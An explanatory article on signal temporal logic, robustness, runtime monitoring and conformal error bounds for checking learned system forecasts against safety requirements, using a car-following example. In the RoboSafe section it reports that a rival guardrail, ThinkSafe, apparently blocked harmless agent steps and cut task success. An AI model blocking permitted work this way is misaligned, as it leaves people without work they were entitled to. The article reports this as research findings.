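# Safety requirements over time for learned dynamical systems, and how predicted behaviour is checked against them

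## Safety requirements as formulas over time

A dynamical system is anything whose condition at one moment shapes its condition at the next, such as a car in traffic, an aircraft pulling out of a dive, or a robot arm. Engineers can derive a model of such a system from physics, or they can fit one, usually a neural network, to recordings of the system at work. A fitted model, called a learned dynamics model, predicts what comes next from what has happened so far.

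Safety requirements for these systems nearly always refer to time. For example, a car has to keep two metres from the one ahead for the next few seconds, and an aircraft that has lost height has to regain it before a deadline. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues observe in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers typically state requirements for software-controlled machines as properties of signals over time, and that these properties are hard to write down. A single instant isn't enough to determine whether a system meets them, so a program that checks them needs a sequence of instants and an unambiguous language for stating the requirements.

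Researchers disagree about whether such a program should examine the behaviour so far, the states a model predicts, a verdict a model predicts directly, or a bound on every possible future of the system. Much of this work still uses the same language, signal temporal logic (STL).

### State, trajectory and forecast

The state of a system at a time step is the list of numbers that describe it at that step. For a car following another, these are the gap between the cars in metres, the speed of the follower and the speed of the leader. A trajectory is a sequence of states, one per time step, written x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. The requirements below count time in steps, whose length in seconds depends on the sensors' sampling rate.

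The learned dynamics model predicts later states from earlier ones and, where there are any, from actions such as braking. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give a general form in which the predictor takes the observed states x(0) to x(t) at time t and returns a forecast of the next H states. They used a long short-term memory network, a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary forward, but their definitions allow any predictor. They join the observed states and the forecast into one sequence, which has the same form as a recording of a completed drive. Any test that works on recorded trajectories therefore also works on this sequence, though the forecast part can be wrong.

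Suppose the gap is 6.0 m now and the model forecasts 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.2, 3.8 and 4.3 m for the next six steps. The follower gets closer until step 4 and then drops back. This forecast satisfies one reasonable safety requirement but violates another.

### Where the language came from

The language of these formulas began in the study of computer programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted a system of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future, to programs that run at the same time. Earlier methods for proving programs correct dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. An operating system should never stop, so its correctness has to be defined by how it behaves while it runs. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout every execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises,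 another follows later, as when a program requests a resource and the system grants it. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1990) credits him with bringing temporal logic to computer scientists.

Pnueli deliberately left out clock time. He treated whether a response comes within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate, quantitative question. He also said that his framework covers any system that evolves in discrete steps, including programs that drive robots, though all his examples came from programming.

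Safety requirements for a car must distinguish 10 milliseconds from 10 seconds. Metric temporal logic and its relative, metric interval temporal logic, attached time intervals to the operators, but their elementary statements were still true-or-false propositions. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which added a fixed mapping from continuous values to propositions so that formulas could include conditions on a voltage or a distance. They also automatically generated a monitor from a formula, a program that checks whether a signal of limited length has the property, and ran a prototype on simulation traces. They were interested in electronics, and the case studies in their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, concern memory chips.

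These checks still gave only a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies a requirement. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), Fainekos and Pappas illustrated this with two signals that satisfy the same requirement: if the value drops below −10, it also rises above 10 within two time units. One signal satisfies it comfortably, but the other does so by such a small margin that a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail. They therefore defined robustness, a number that measures how far a signal is from the opposite verdict. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler restated robustness for STL using only minimum, maximum and a change of sign. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) applies this form to electricity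 grids, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still builds on the same rules.

### Building a formula

The smallest part of a formula is a predicate, a condition on a single state that is either true or false. A predicate is true when its function h of the state is at least zero. For "the gap is at least 2 m", the natural choice is h = gap − 2. At a gap of 6.0 m, h is 4.0 and the predicate is true; at 1.5 m, h is −0.5 and it is false.

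A predicate can combine several components of the state. "The follower is at least half a second behind the leader" becomes h = gap − 0.5 × speed, with speed in metres per second. But a predicate cannot compare values from different moments, which Donzé and Maler list as a drawback of the simple form of the language. "The gap shrinks by at most 1 m per step" is a predicate only if the state also contains the previous gap. Using a predicate also requires computing h, which is trivial for a gap in metres but much harder for a model that predicts camera images.

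The connectives "not", "and" and "or" apply to predicates as in ordinary logic. "If φ then ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ", where φ and ψ (phi and psi) stand for any formulas.

Time enters through three operators, each with an interval [a, b] that counts steps from the present one:

- always[a,b] φ: φ is true at every step from a to b.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ is true at one or more steps from a to b.
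- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ is true at some step from a to b, and φ is true at every step before that one.

The formula always[0,4] (gap ≥ 2) means that the gap is at least 2 m now and for the next four steps. Operators can be nested, in which case the inner operator's interval is counted from each step in the outer operator's interval. For example, always[0,4] eventually[0,2] φ means that for every step from 0 to 4, φ holds at that step or at one of the next two.

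The full grammar is short, because "until" can generate the other two temporal operators:

φ ::= True | μ | not φ | φ and φ | φ until[a,b] φ

Here μ stands for any predicate, and a formula takes one of the five listed forms, with any smaller formulas inside it built the same way. "Eventually φ" is defined as "True until φ", since True holds at every step. "Always φ" is defined as "not eventually not φ", meaning that there is no step at which φ is false. Many versions also include past-time counterparts of these operators, such as "φ has held ever since ψ", which require no forecast when all the states in question have already occurred.

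### Robustness

Robustness, written ρ (rho), replaces true and false with a number. The robustness of a predicate is the value of its function h. The robustness of a larger formula is computed from that of its parts, with a rule for each connective or operator.

| Formula | True at step k when | Robustness at step k |
|---|---|---|
| predicate μ with function h | h(x(k)) ≥ 0 | h(x(k)) |
| not φ | φ is false at k | −ρ(φ, k) |
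| φ and ψ | both are true at k | min(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at k | max(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k)) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every step from k+a to k+b | smallest ρ(φ, j) for j from k+a to k+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some step from k+a to k+b | largest ρ(φ, j) for j from k+a to k+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some step j from k+a to k+b, and φ at every step from k to j−1 | largest value, over those j, of min(ρ(ψ, j), smallest ρ(φ, i) for i from k to j−1) |

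The constant True has robustness plus infinity, and so does a minimum over no steps at all.

A conjunction takes the minimum of its parts' values because it is only as safe as its weaker half, and a disjunction takes the maximum because its stronger half suffices. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) describes the temporal operators as conjunctions and disjunctions along the time axis. For example, "always over steps 0 to 4" is a conjunction of five conditions, one per step, so its value is the minimum of five numbers.

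An example of an "until" requirement is that the car keeps a gap of at least 3 m until, at some step from 4 to 6, the gap is again at least 4 m. Taking step 4 as the moment of recovery yields −0.8, because the gap there is 3.2 m. Step 5 yields −0.2. Step 6 yields 0.2, the smaller of two margins: the gap exceeds 4 m by 0.3 at step 6, and it exceeds 3 m by at least 0.2 over steps 0 to 5. The robustness is the largest of the three results, 0.2. Definitions of "until" differ on whether the left-hand condition must hold at the present step. Fainekos and Pappas do not require this, but the robustness definition of Donzé and Maler does, as does the table above.

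A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the formula could be either true or false. For example, when the gap is exactly 2 m, "gap ≥ 2" is true and "not (gap ≥ 2)" is false, but both have robustness zero. Even a tiny disturbance may then change whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

The size of the robustness value matters as well as its sign. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal has robustness ε, every other signal that stays less than |ε| away from it at every moment gets the same verdict. So if a forecast meets a distance requirement with robustness 1.2 m, and the true gap differs from the forecast by less than 1.2 m at every relevant step, the car meets the requirement too. The actual forecast errors have to be measured separately, on held-out drives.

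In the original definition, a predicate's value is the distance from the current state to the boundary where its truth value changes. The STL version accepts any function h, so the tube is measured in values of h, which may not correspond to metres of movement. They do correspond when h = gap − 2. Using h = 10 × (gap − 2) instead makes every margin ten times as large, although the same trajectories satisfy the same formulas.

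The number can also understate the true margin, which errs on the side of caution. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the requirement "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The two ranges together cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by up to 2 without violating the requirement. The recursive rules compute the margin for each range separately, which is 1 in both cases, and return 1. In an extreme case, with the signal again at 0, they return zero for "always at least 0, or at most 0", a formula that no signal can violate. If h measures distance, the number equals the true margin for satisfied formulas that contain only predicates, "and" and "always". Plain distance requirements have this form.

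### Never too close, and back in time

Requirements for physical systems still use Pnueli's distinction between invariance and eventuality. A safety requirement in the narrow sense is that something bad never happens, for example that the gap never falls below 2 m. A response requirement is that the system corrects a disturbance in time. For example, if the gap falls below 4 m, which is uncomfortable but not an emergency, the follower must soon widen it again.

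Lindemann and colleagues used one of each for a simulated car in a long left turn. From ten seconds into the drive, its deviation from the centre of the lane was never to exceed 2.25. And whenever the deviation reached 1.25, a phase of five seconds below that threshold had to begin within the next five seconds:

always[10,∞) ( if deviation ≥ 1.25 then eventually[0,5] always[0,5] (deviation ≤ 1.25) )

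The "always" inside the "eventually" requires the car to stay near the centre once it has returned. Maler and Ničković describe the same pattern for a circuit, where the signal has to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. A formula without the inner "always" is easier to satisfy, sometimes in ways its author did not intend. For example, a car whose gap runs 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 and so on satisfies "whenever the gap is below 4 m, it is back to 4 m within two steps", because each shortfall ends within two steps, but the gap never settles.

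The deadline determines whether a finite recording can refute the requirement. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, define a liveness property as one which asserts that a program eventually reaches some desirable state. Without a time limit, no finite recording can refute such a claim, because the desirable state might come one step after the recording ends. A finite recording can refute an "always" requirement that has no time limit, but can never confirm it. With a deadline, a recording can show that the response came too late, so "back within two steps" can be refuted just as "never below 2 m" can. The two still differ in practice, because it is too late to act once the gap has fallen below 2 m, while at 3.6 m the follower still has two steps to recover.

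A positive signal that decays towards zero without reaching it never satisfies "eventually at most 0", however close it gets. Fainekos and Pappas take this as a reason to work with bounded time.

### How many steps a formula needs

When every interval in a formula has a finite end, a finite stretch of trajectory decides the formula. The length of that stretch is the formula horizon. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) defines it as the smallest number of steps such that states beyond it make no difference to the verdict, whatever the signal. In practice people compute an upper bound from the shape of the formula, with rules that *Distributed Sequential Receding Horizon Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) sets out as follows:

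- a predicate has horizon 0, because it concerns the present state only;
- "not" leaves the horizon unchanged;
- "and" takes the larger of the two horizons;
- "until[a,b]" takes the larger of the two and adds b.

"Always" and "eventually" derive from "until", so they also add b, the upper end of their interval, to the horizon. When operators are nested, their upper ends add up. In an example from *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019), eventually[0,5] always[0,10], applied to a predicate, has horizon 5 + 10 = 15. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses the same idea, the largest amount of future time that evaluating a formula can need.

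How far ahead a model has to predict depends on the formula's horizon. If a formula with horizon L starts to apply at step s, then at the present time t the model has to predict s + L − t further steps, as Lindemann and colleagues work out. This means predicting all L steps if the formula starts to apply now, but only L − 3 if it started three steps ago, because three steps have already been observed. For a simulated F-16 fighter, they required an altitude of at least 750 m for the next 200 steps, which is a two-second forecast at 100 samples per second.

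The method assumes that every interval is bounded, but the outer "always" in each of the two lane-keeping formulas above has no end time. Presumably it ends when the simulated turn does. This causes no problem in an experiment with runs of fixed length, but a monitor on a real road would need an explicit end time.

When a forecast is shorter than the horizon, we need a rule for events that have not occurred by the time it ends. Maler and Ničković use what they call strong semantics, which requires the awaited event to occur before the signal ends. A response that would have come just after the last predicted step therefore counts as absent. This rule is clear and errs on the side of reporting violations, but a reported violation may be due only to the length of the forecast, not to the car's behaviour.

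### One forecast, two requirements

The forecast of the gap can now go through both kinds of requirement. The distance requirement is that over steps 0 to 4 the gap is always at least 2 m:

always[0,4] (gap ≥ 2)

The recovery requirement is that whenever, over steps 0 to 4, the gap is below 4 m, it is back to 4 m within two steps:

always[0,4] ( if gap < 4 then eventually[0,2] (gap ≥ 4) )

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
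|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Gap − 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | | |
| Gap − 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Largest "gap − 4" from this step to two steps later | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | | |

The smallest entry in the row "gap − 2" is 1.2, at step 4, so the forecast satisfies the distance requirement with 1.2 m to spare. Its horizon is four steps.

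The recovery requirement, "if the gap is below 4 m then it recovers", means "the gap is at least 4 m, or it recovers within two steps". The interval [0,2] includes the present step, so the part before the "or" is redundant, and the robustness at each step is the largest value of "gap − 4" from that step to two steps later. The bottom row of the table shows these values. At step 3 the gap has dropped to 3.6 m, and by step 5, the end of the recovery window, it has reached only 3.8 m. The largest value of "gap − 4" in that window is therefore −0.2. This is also the smallest entry in the row, so the recovery requirement has robustness −0.2 and the forecast violates it.

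The deadline for step 4 is step 6, which the car meets with a gap of 4.3 m. This is why the horizon is 4 + 2 = 6 steps, although the requirement mentions only steps 0 to 4. In this forecast, the failure is certain once step 5 is known. If the gap at step 3 had been 4.1 m instead of 3.6 m, the result would have depended on step 6. A monitor has to allow for such cases because the trajectory isn't known in advance.

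If the forecast is cut off after step 4 and the rules are applied to the remaining steps, the window from step 3 contains −0.4 and −0.8, the window from step 4 contains only −0.8, and the formula has the value −0.8. The verdict happens to be correct here, but the value would also be −0.8 if the gap returned to 5 m at step 5, in which case the full forecast would satisfy the requirement.

It would also take a larger forecast error to overturn the pass on distance than the failure on recovery. The pass would be wrong only if the actual gap were more than 1.2 m below its forecast at step 4, or below it by an even larger margin at one of steps 0 to 3. The failure would be wrong if the gap at step 5 were 4.1 m instead of the forecast 3.8 m, an error of only 0.3 m. A model with typical errors of half a metre would therefore settle the distance verdict but leave the recovery verdict uncertain.

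### What the number leaves out

In the example every predicate is measured in metres. Requirements often mix quantities, and the minimum over the values of h then compares numbers that have no common scale. Suppose that the gap must be at least 2 m and the speed at most 15 metres per second, and that the car has a gap of 3.2 m at 14.5 metres per second. The margins are 1.2 and 0.5, so the robustness is 0.5 and speed appears to be the tighter constraint. In kilometres per hour, the limit is 54 and the speed is 52.2. The speed margin becomes 1.8, the robustness becomes 1.2, and the gap appears to be tighter. The choice of units changes the size of the robustness but not its sign, so it affects any ranking of trajectories by robustness and any error bound on it. Dividing each margin by a typical value removes the units, but the result then depends on the typical values chosen.

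The robustness of an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment. A car that holds 6 m for four steps and then dips to 3.2 m scores 1.2 on the distance requirement, the same as a car that stays at 3.2 m for all five steps. The robustness of an "eventually" requirement depends only on the best moment. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that must become positive at some point within a time window. One is positive for much of the window, another has a single short spike, and the last rises just before the deadline. All three have the same robustness because they reach the same peak. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* proposes a cumulative measure as an alternative.

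The signal that rises just before the deadline would violate the formula if it rose slightly later, but its robustness does not measure this margin. In the car example, the value of −0.2 m does not show that the recovery comes only one step late, and that the same forecast would pass if the formula allowed three steps instead of two. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could move earlier or later before the verdict changes. This is relevant to learned models because a forecast may get the shape of a manoeuvre right and its timing wrong.

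The calculation also leaves out what happens between steps. A gap could measure 2.1 m at two consecutive samples and still fall to 1.9 m in between. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a result checked on samples also holds for the continuous signal. In essence, the signal must not be able to change more between samples than its robustness allows. This is easy to arrange for a slowly changing quantity, such as a gap, sampled at a high rate, but it still has to be checked.

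Robustness describes a single trajectory, which either satisfies a formula or does not, so it is not a probability. Donzé and Maler note that probabilities apply only to a set of behaviours. Lindemann and colleagues show ten runs of a random system that meets its requirement with probability 0.5. Each run has its own robustness, and none of these values is 0.5. Similarly, a forecast that keeps the required distance with 1.2 m to spare has the same margin whether the model behind it is rarely wrong by more than 0.1 m or often wrong by 2 m. Distinguishing the two models requires a record of past forecast errors.

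## Judging only behaviour that has been observed

A monitor that makes no forecasts needs no record of forecast errors. It applies the formula to the states seen so far and gives a final verdict only when those states determine whether the formula holds. This practice is called runtime verification, and its main advantage is that it assumes little. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast it with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and so requires a precise description of that system. Runtime verification examines only the current execution, so it works on a black box (a system nobody has a model of) and avoids the huge sets of states that model checkers often have to generate.

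The case for judging only observed behaviour is stronger still when the available model is learned. Suppose that a car's controller plans with a learned dynamics model and the monitor forecasts with the same model. If the model wrongly predicts a safe gap, that one error leads the controller to choose the manoeuvre and the monitor to approve it. A monitor that uses only the measured gap is not affected by that error. In *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) discuss an earlier proposal to fill in the missing part of a trajectory with a predictor, and object that the resulting value "cannot be formally trusted" while data are missing. A violation found in observed states has already happened, if the sensors are right and the formula expresses what its author meant.

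### Met, broken or undecided

A formula usually concerns more steps than the monitor has seen. A monitor that can answer only true or false must then guess. Bauer and colleagues give it a third answer. They work with linear temporal logic (LTL), the language that grew out of Pnueli's work on programs, and define the verdict on an unfinished trajectory by its possible continuations:

- the formula is met if every continuation satisfies it;
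- it is broken if no continuation satisfies it;
- otherwise it is undecided (their word is "inconclusive").

One example is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. If something bad happens before the call, the program has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that. If the program makes the call first, it has satisfied the rule, whatever happens afterwards. Until one of these happens, whether the program satisfies the rule is undecided.

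Suppose the car's gap must always be at least 2 m over steps 0 to 4, and the monitor has recorded gaps of 6.0, 5.1 and 4.0 m so far. The requirement is undecided, because the gap at steps 3 and 4 could fall on either side of 2 m. A gap of 1.8 m at step 3 would break the requirement immediately, but the monitor cannot confirm that the car has met it until step 4. By contrast, an "eventually" requirement is met as soon as there is one step where its condition holds, but the monitor cannot confirm that it has been broken until the end of its interval.

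The verdicts "met" and "broken" are final because they account for every possible continuation, and no sound monitor could reach them earlier. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer and colleagues require both properties of any monitoring logic, saying that its verdicts should be neither premature nor overcautious. The monitor is a finite-state machine that reads one state at a time and outputs one of the three verdicts. For the journal version of their first paper, Bauer and colleagues built such machines for a well-known collection of LTL specifications, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. A monitor of that size can run alongside a controller with little computational overhead.

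### Bounds on the final robustness

The verdict "undecided" applies both to a car that has kept a 6 m gap throughout and to one whose gap has just dropped to 2.1 m. To tell such cases apart, Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval for the robustness of the finished trajectory, from the smallest to the largest value that any completion could give. The formula is met if the lower end is positive and broken if the upper end is negative.

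The calculation follows the ordinary robustness rules, with intervals in place of numbers. A predicate has its measured value h at an observed step, and the interval from the lowest to the highest value h can take at an unseen step. "Not" turns the interval from a to b into the interval from −b to −a. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends, while "or" and "eventually" take the maxima.

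Suppose the car's sensor covers gaps from 0 to 100 m, so that h = gap − 2 always lies between −2 and 98. The first three gaps give h values of 4.0, 3.1 and 2.0, and h could be anything from −2 to 98 at each of the two steps not yet observed. The final robustness is the minimum of h over all five steps, so it lies between −2 and 2.0. It cannot exceed 2.0 because the gap has already fallen to 4.0 m, and later steps cannot raise the minimum. It could be as low as −2 only because the gap could in principle be zero at step 3 or 4.

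If the gap goes on shrinking by 1.1 m per step, the monitor produces this record:

| Latest step seen | Gap (m) | Final robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −2 to 4.0 | undecided |
| 1 | 5.1 | −2 to 3.1 | undecided |
| 2 | 4.0 | −2 to 2.0 | undecided |
| 3 | 2.9 | −2 to 0.9 | undecided |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | broken |

New states can only narrow the interval or leave it unchanged. It is still very wide at step 3, because the completions include one in which the gap drops from 2.9 m to zero in a single step. The car may be physically unable to do that, but excluding such completions would require an assumption about how fast the gap can change, which would itself be a model.

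Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules return the exact range of robustness over all completions, but they prove the slightly weaker claim that the final robustness always lies inside the computed interval. That interval can be wider than the exact range when a formula uses the same unseen value twice. For example, the rules return −2 to 98 for "the gap is at least 2 m, or it is not" at an unseen step, although the robustness of that formula can never be negative. The extra width can delay a verdict, but any verdict reached is still correct.

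The test cases for the method included industrial simulation models of cars. A single simulation typically takes several hours, and the monitor can stop it as soon as the verdict is certain. In most experiments this saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time, while the monitor added less than 1%. A violation in simulation wastes only computing time, but on a real road the same verdict, reached at the same step, may come after the damage has happened.

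### Formulas that look back

A controller may need an answer at step 2, when the distance requirement is still undecided. Past-time formulas can be evaluated at every step once enough steps have passed to fill the longest window, because their intervals count backwards from the present step. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) defines past-time STL with backward versions of "always" and "eventually". At step t, the backward "always" over the interval [a,b] takes the smallest robustness of its subformula between steps t − b and t − a, and the backward "eventually" takes the largest. The paper's monitor has to estimate the history from camera images, which adds a source of error.

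For the car at step 2, the requirement "the gap has been at least 2 m at this step and the previous two" has robustness 2.0, the smallest of the margins 4.0, 3.1 and 2.0 at those three steps. This result is definite, but it doesn't cover steps 3 and 4.

Bounded requirements about the future can be rewritten as requirements about the past. "Always at least 2 m over steps 0 to 4" has the same robustness as "at least 2 m now and for the last four steps", evaluated at step 4. The recovery requirement, that a gap below 4 m is back to 4 m within two steps, becomes "the gap has been at least 4 m now or at one of the last two steps", which the monitor evaluates at every step as each deadline arrives. The rewritten requirement gives a verdict no earlier than the original, but the monitor can compute one at every step because the window it covers has already ended.

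### Checking a household robot's recent actions

Looking back is also a current method for robots that take instructions in words. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions as it works, for household agents that plan with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images and text. One of its two modules evaluates "temporal predicates" over the agent's recent actions. In the terminology used here these are short formulas, since each one concerns a sequence. There are three types:

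- A prerequisite predicate checks that a required action has already taken place before a risky one. For example, the agent must take the fork out of the microwave before turning the microwave on.
- An obligation predicate checks that a corrective action follows a risky one within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on.
- An adjacency predicate checks that the response follows its trigger immediately.

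At the start of a task, the guardrail's own vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the instruction and derives the predicates, each with a trigger, a response and a step limit. Ordinary Python code then checks them against the log of actions. When the code finds a violation, the guardrail inserts the missing action into the agent's plan, and the agent then resumes its task.

The tests ran three agents built on GPT-4o on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe household tasks, in the AI2-THOR simulator. On long tasks with constraints on the order or timing of actions, the unguarded agents produced a safe plan in 10.00% of cases on average and carried one out in 8.00%. With *RoboSafe*, these figures rose to 36.67% and 32.00%. ThinkSafe, a rival guardrail that uses a model to judge the harm in each action, lowered the rate of safe plans to 6.00%, apparently because it blocked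 harmless steps. On harmless tasks, agents succeeded in 89.00% of cases with *RoboSafe*, 7.22 percentage points below the unguarded agents, and in 24.11% with ThinkSafe.

The gain is large in relative terms, but the guarded agents still failed to produce a safe plan in nearly two thirds of the long tasks. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from looking back, because the other module checks the next action against the current scene and the ablation experiments never switch either module off. They vary the guardrail's vision-language model and a retrieval setting instead. In the trials on a physical robot arm, the agent swung a knife and dropped a wooden block. These are dangerous single actions, so the trials did not test constraints over time.

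This kind of agent suits a monitor without forecasts because it proposes each action before carrying it out. The guardrail can therefore catch a missing prerequisite while the microwave is still off. A monitor could also inspect the commands a car's controller issues, but a command to brake or accelerate does not by itself determine the next gap, which also depends on the other car and the road.

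### How much warning an observed verdict can give

In the drive above, the monitor reports a broken distance requirement at step 4, when the gap is already too small at 1.8 m. Between steps 1 and 2 the gap shrank by 1.1 m, and at that rate it would reach 1.8 m at step 4. A straight-line prediction from those two readings would have left two steps in which to brake.

A monitor that judges only observed behaviour can give earlier warning by testing a stricter limit than the real one. If the gap must not fall below 2 m, the monitor can check whether it falls below 3 m. The stricter requirement is violated at step 3, when the gap is 2.9 m, one step before the car crosses the real limit. The verdict is still based on a measurement and requires no model. For a water tank that takes hours to fill, a stricter threshold may give enough warning.

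The warning time is roughly the extra margin divided by the speed at which the gap closes. An extra metre gives ten steps of warning if the gap shrinks by 0.1 m per step, but less than one step if it shrinks by 1.1 m per step. If the gap shrinks by 2 m per step, it can go from 3.5 m to 1.5 m between two readings and violate both formulas at once. To guarantee n steps of warning, the extra margin must be at least the most the gap can shrink in n steps.

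Braking uses up another v²/(2a) metres of the gap, where v is the closing speed in m/s and a is the rate at which the brakes reduce it, in m/s². With a = 4, that is 0.5 m at a closing speed of 2 m/s and 18 m at 12 m/s. A fixed threshold that is safe at the higher speed would therefore be at least 20 m, and the alarm would sound in every slow queue.

The threshold can instead depend on the closing speed v, with h = gap − 2 − v²/(2a) whenever the gap is shrinking. The monitor still checks only the observed present state, but the last term predicts the car's braking distance from an assumed deceleration a. The verdict can therefore be wrong if this braking model is wrong. For example, if the road is wet and the deceleration is really 2, lower than assumed, the predicate can be true when the car can no longer stop in time.

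The remedy works poorly for response requirements too, but for a different reason. Suppose the gap has fallen to 3.6 m and must return to 4 m within two steps. Raising the target to 4.5 m does not give an earlier warning, because the gap could still reach 4.5 m at the last permitted step. Shortening the deadline to one step does, but the monitor then raises an alarm whenever the gap takes two steps to recover, which the original requirement allows.

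No finite record can refute a response requirement that has no deadline, and if the requirement covers every future request, no finite record can confirm it either. Bauer and colleagues give the example "every request is finally acknowledged", for which the verdict is always undecided. The robustness interval has the same problem. Deshmukh and colleagues note that, for formulas of this type, it always spans the full range of the predicate.

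Both groups offer a weaker output for such cases. Bauer and colleagues split "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", and the formula is presumably false while a request is still waiting. Deshmukh and colleagues compute a nominal robustness from the observed steps alone. Both outputs describe the behaviour so far and, unlike the verdicts "met" and "broken", can be reversed by the next state.

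### What can make each verdict wrong

Sensing error affects both observed and forecast verdicts, but to different extents. If every gap reading is within 0.1 m of the truth, so is the observed robustness of the distance requirement, because taking a minimum cannot enlarge an error. A monitor can allow for sensing error by treating each reading as a small interval. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) extends online monitoring to imprecise signals in general, with verdicts that can express partial guarantees.

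A forecast can magnify the same error. At step 2, the straight-line forecast of the gap at step 4 is three times the latest reading minus twice the one before, or 3 × 4.0 − 2 × 5.1 = 1.8 m. If both readings are off by 0.1 m in opposite directions, the forecast is off by 0.5 m.

Model error adds to this, and it usually grows with the number of steps forecast. If the gap closes 0.2 m per step more slowly than forecast, the forecast gap is 0.2 m too small after one step and 0.4 m too small after two. The alarm at step 2 would then be false, because the violation forecast for step 4 is only 0.2 m. Waiting until step 3 halves the error but also halves the time left for braking.

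| Source of error | Verdict on observed states | Verdict on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing error | A gap of 1.9 m that the sensor reads as 2.1 m passes the test. | The forecast starts from the wrong reading and can magnify the error. |
| Badly written formula | The verdict is correct for the wrong requirement: a rule about forks in the microwave lets a spoon through. | The same. |
| Model error | None, unless the formula contains a model, such as an assumed braking distance. | The system departs from the forecast, usually by more the longer the formula's horizon. |

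## Predicting the states, then testing the formula

A monitor that uses forecasts can reach a verdict while there is still time to brake, but the forecasts may be wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues concluded that nobody can formally trust a verdict based on a forecast. Lindemann and colleagues respond by measuring the forecast error. Their monitor computes the robustness of the observed states followed by the predicted ones, then subtracts an allowance for forecast error. The allowance comes from recorded runs, where both the prediction and the actual outcome are known.

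The learned model does not depend on the formula, so an engineer who has trained a model to predict the gap between two cars can use it to test both the distance requirement and the recovery requirement without retraining it. Earlier monitors with comparable guarantees used predictors trained for one task, so a new requirement meant new training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that check robot behaviour, still describes the approach as combining a black-box trajectory predictor with an error margin from a statistical method called conformal prediction.

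### From past errors to an error bound

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on held-out runs to compute an error bound that holds with a stated probability. The held-out runs, called the calibration set, are recordings that were not used to train the predictor. Each run gets a score, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was, for example the difference between the predicted and the actual gap at step 4. The method then finds a bound C such that the next run's score is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is an error probability chosen by the engineer.

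The bound follows from a ranking argument. Suppose that the n calibration runs and the new run come independently from the same source. If we rank all n + 1 scores from smallest to largest, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The probability that it is among the p smallest is therefore p/(n + 1). We need the smallest p for which this is at least 1 − δ:

p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

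The brackets mean "round up". C is the p-th smallest of the n calibration scores. With 19 runs and δ = 0.1, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so C is the 18th smallest score. The new score exceeds C only if it is one of the two largest of all 20 scores, which has probability 2/20.

When p is larger than n, the calibration set is too small and the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound requires n to be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 9 runs for δ = 0.1, 19 for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

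The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it needs no assumption about how the predictor works or how good it is. Even a model that always predicted an unchanged gap would get a valid bound, though probably one too wide to be useful. A better model gets a smaller C at the same probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds an upper limit on coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies within the bound. If the scores vary continuously, coverage is on average at most 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1). With a large calibration set, the rule therefore gives almost exactly the coverage requested.

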